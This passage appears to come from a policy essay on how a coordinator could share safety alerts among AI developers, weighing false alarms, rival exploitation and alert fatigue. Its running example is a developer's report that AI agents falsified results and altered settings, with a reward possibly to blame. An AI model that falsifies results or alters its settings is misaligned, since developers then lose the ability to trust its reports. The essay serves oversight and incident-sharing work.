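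An AI coordinator would receive far fewer reports and couldn't be so selective, so it should keep the burden of a false alarm low. Suppose checking an alert takes each developer three days of staff time, and only one alert in five is real. Each developer then spends 15 staff days for every real problem. That is a small burden compared with discovering, after an expensive training run, that agents had falsified the results used to plan it. If the coordinator asked companies to stop training for a week after each alert, the same rate of false alarms would be intolerable.

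This also makes the system harder to exploit. If a developer invented a problem to slow its rivals, they would spend only a few days checking it, and the developer would have to explain itself publicly on day 90.

A wrong guess about the cause could do more harm than a false alarm. If the day 2 alert named the reward as the cause, a developer that didn't use that reward might skip the check, even though there is a 40% chance that Alder's explanation is wrong. A developer that did use it might drop a harmless practice and assume it had solved the problem. Leaving the cause out of the first alert avoids both mistakes and protects Alder's training methods.

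People could still stop reading the alerts if there are too many. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May brief that sharing too much burdens recipients with "low-value noise". The coordinator should therefore follow up every alert by saying how many developers ran the check, how many found the problem and whether the original report was correct. If nobody else found altered settings and Alder's own finding turned out to be a logging error, the coordinator should withdraw the alert as prominently as it issued it.
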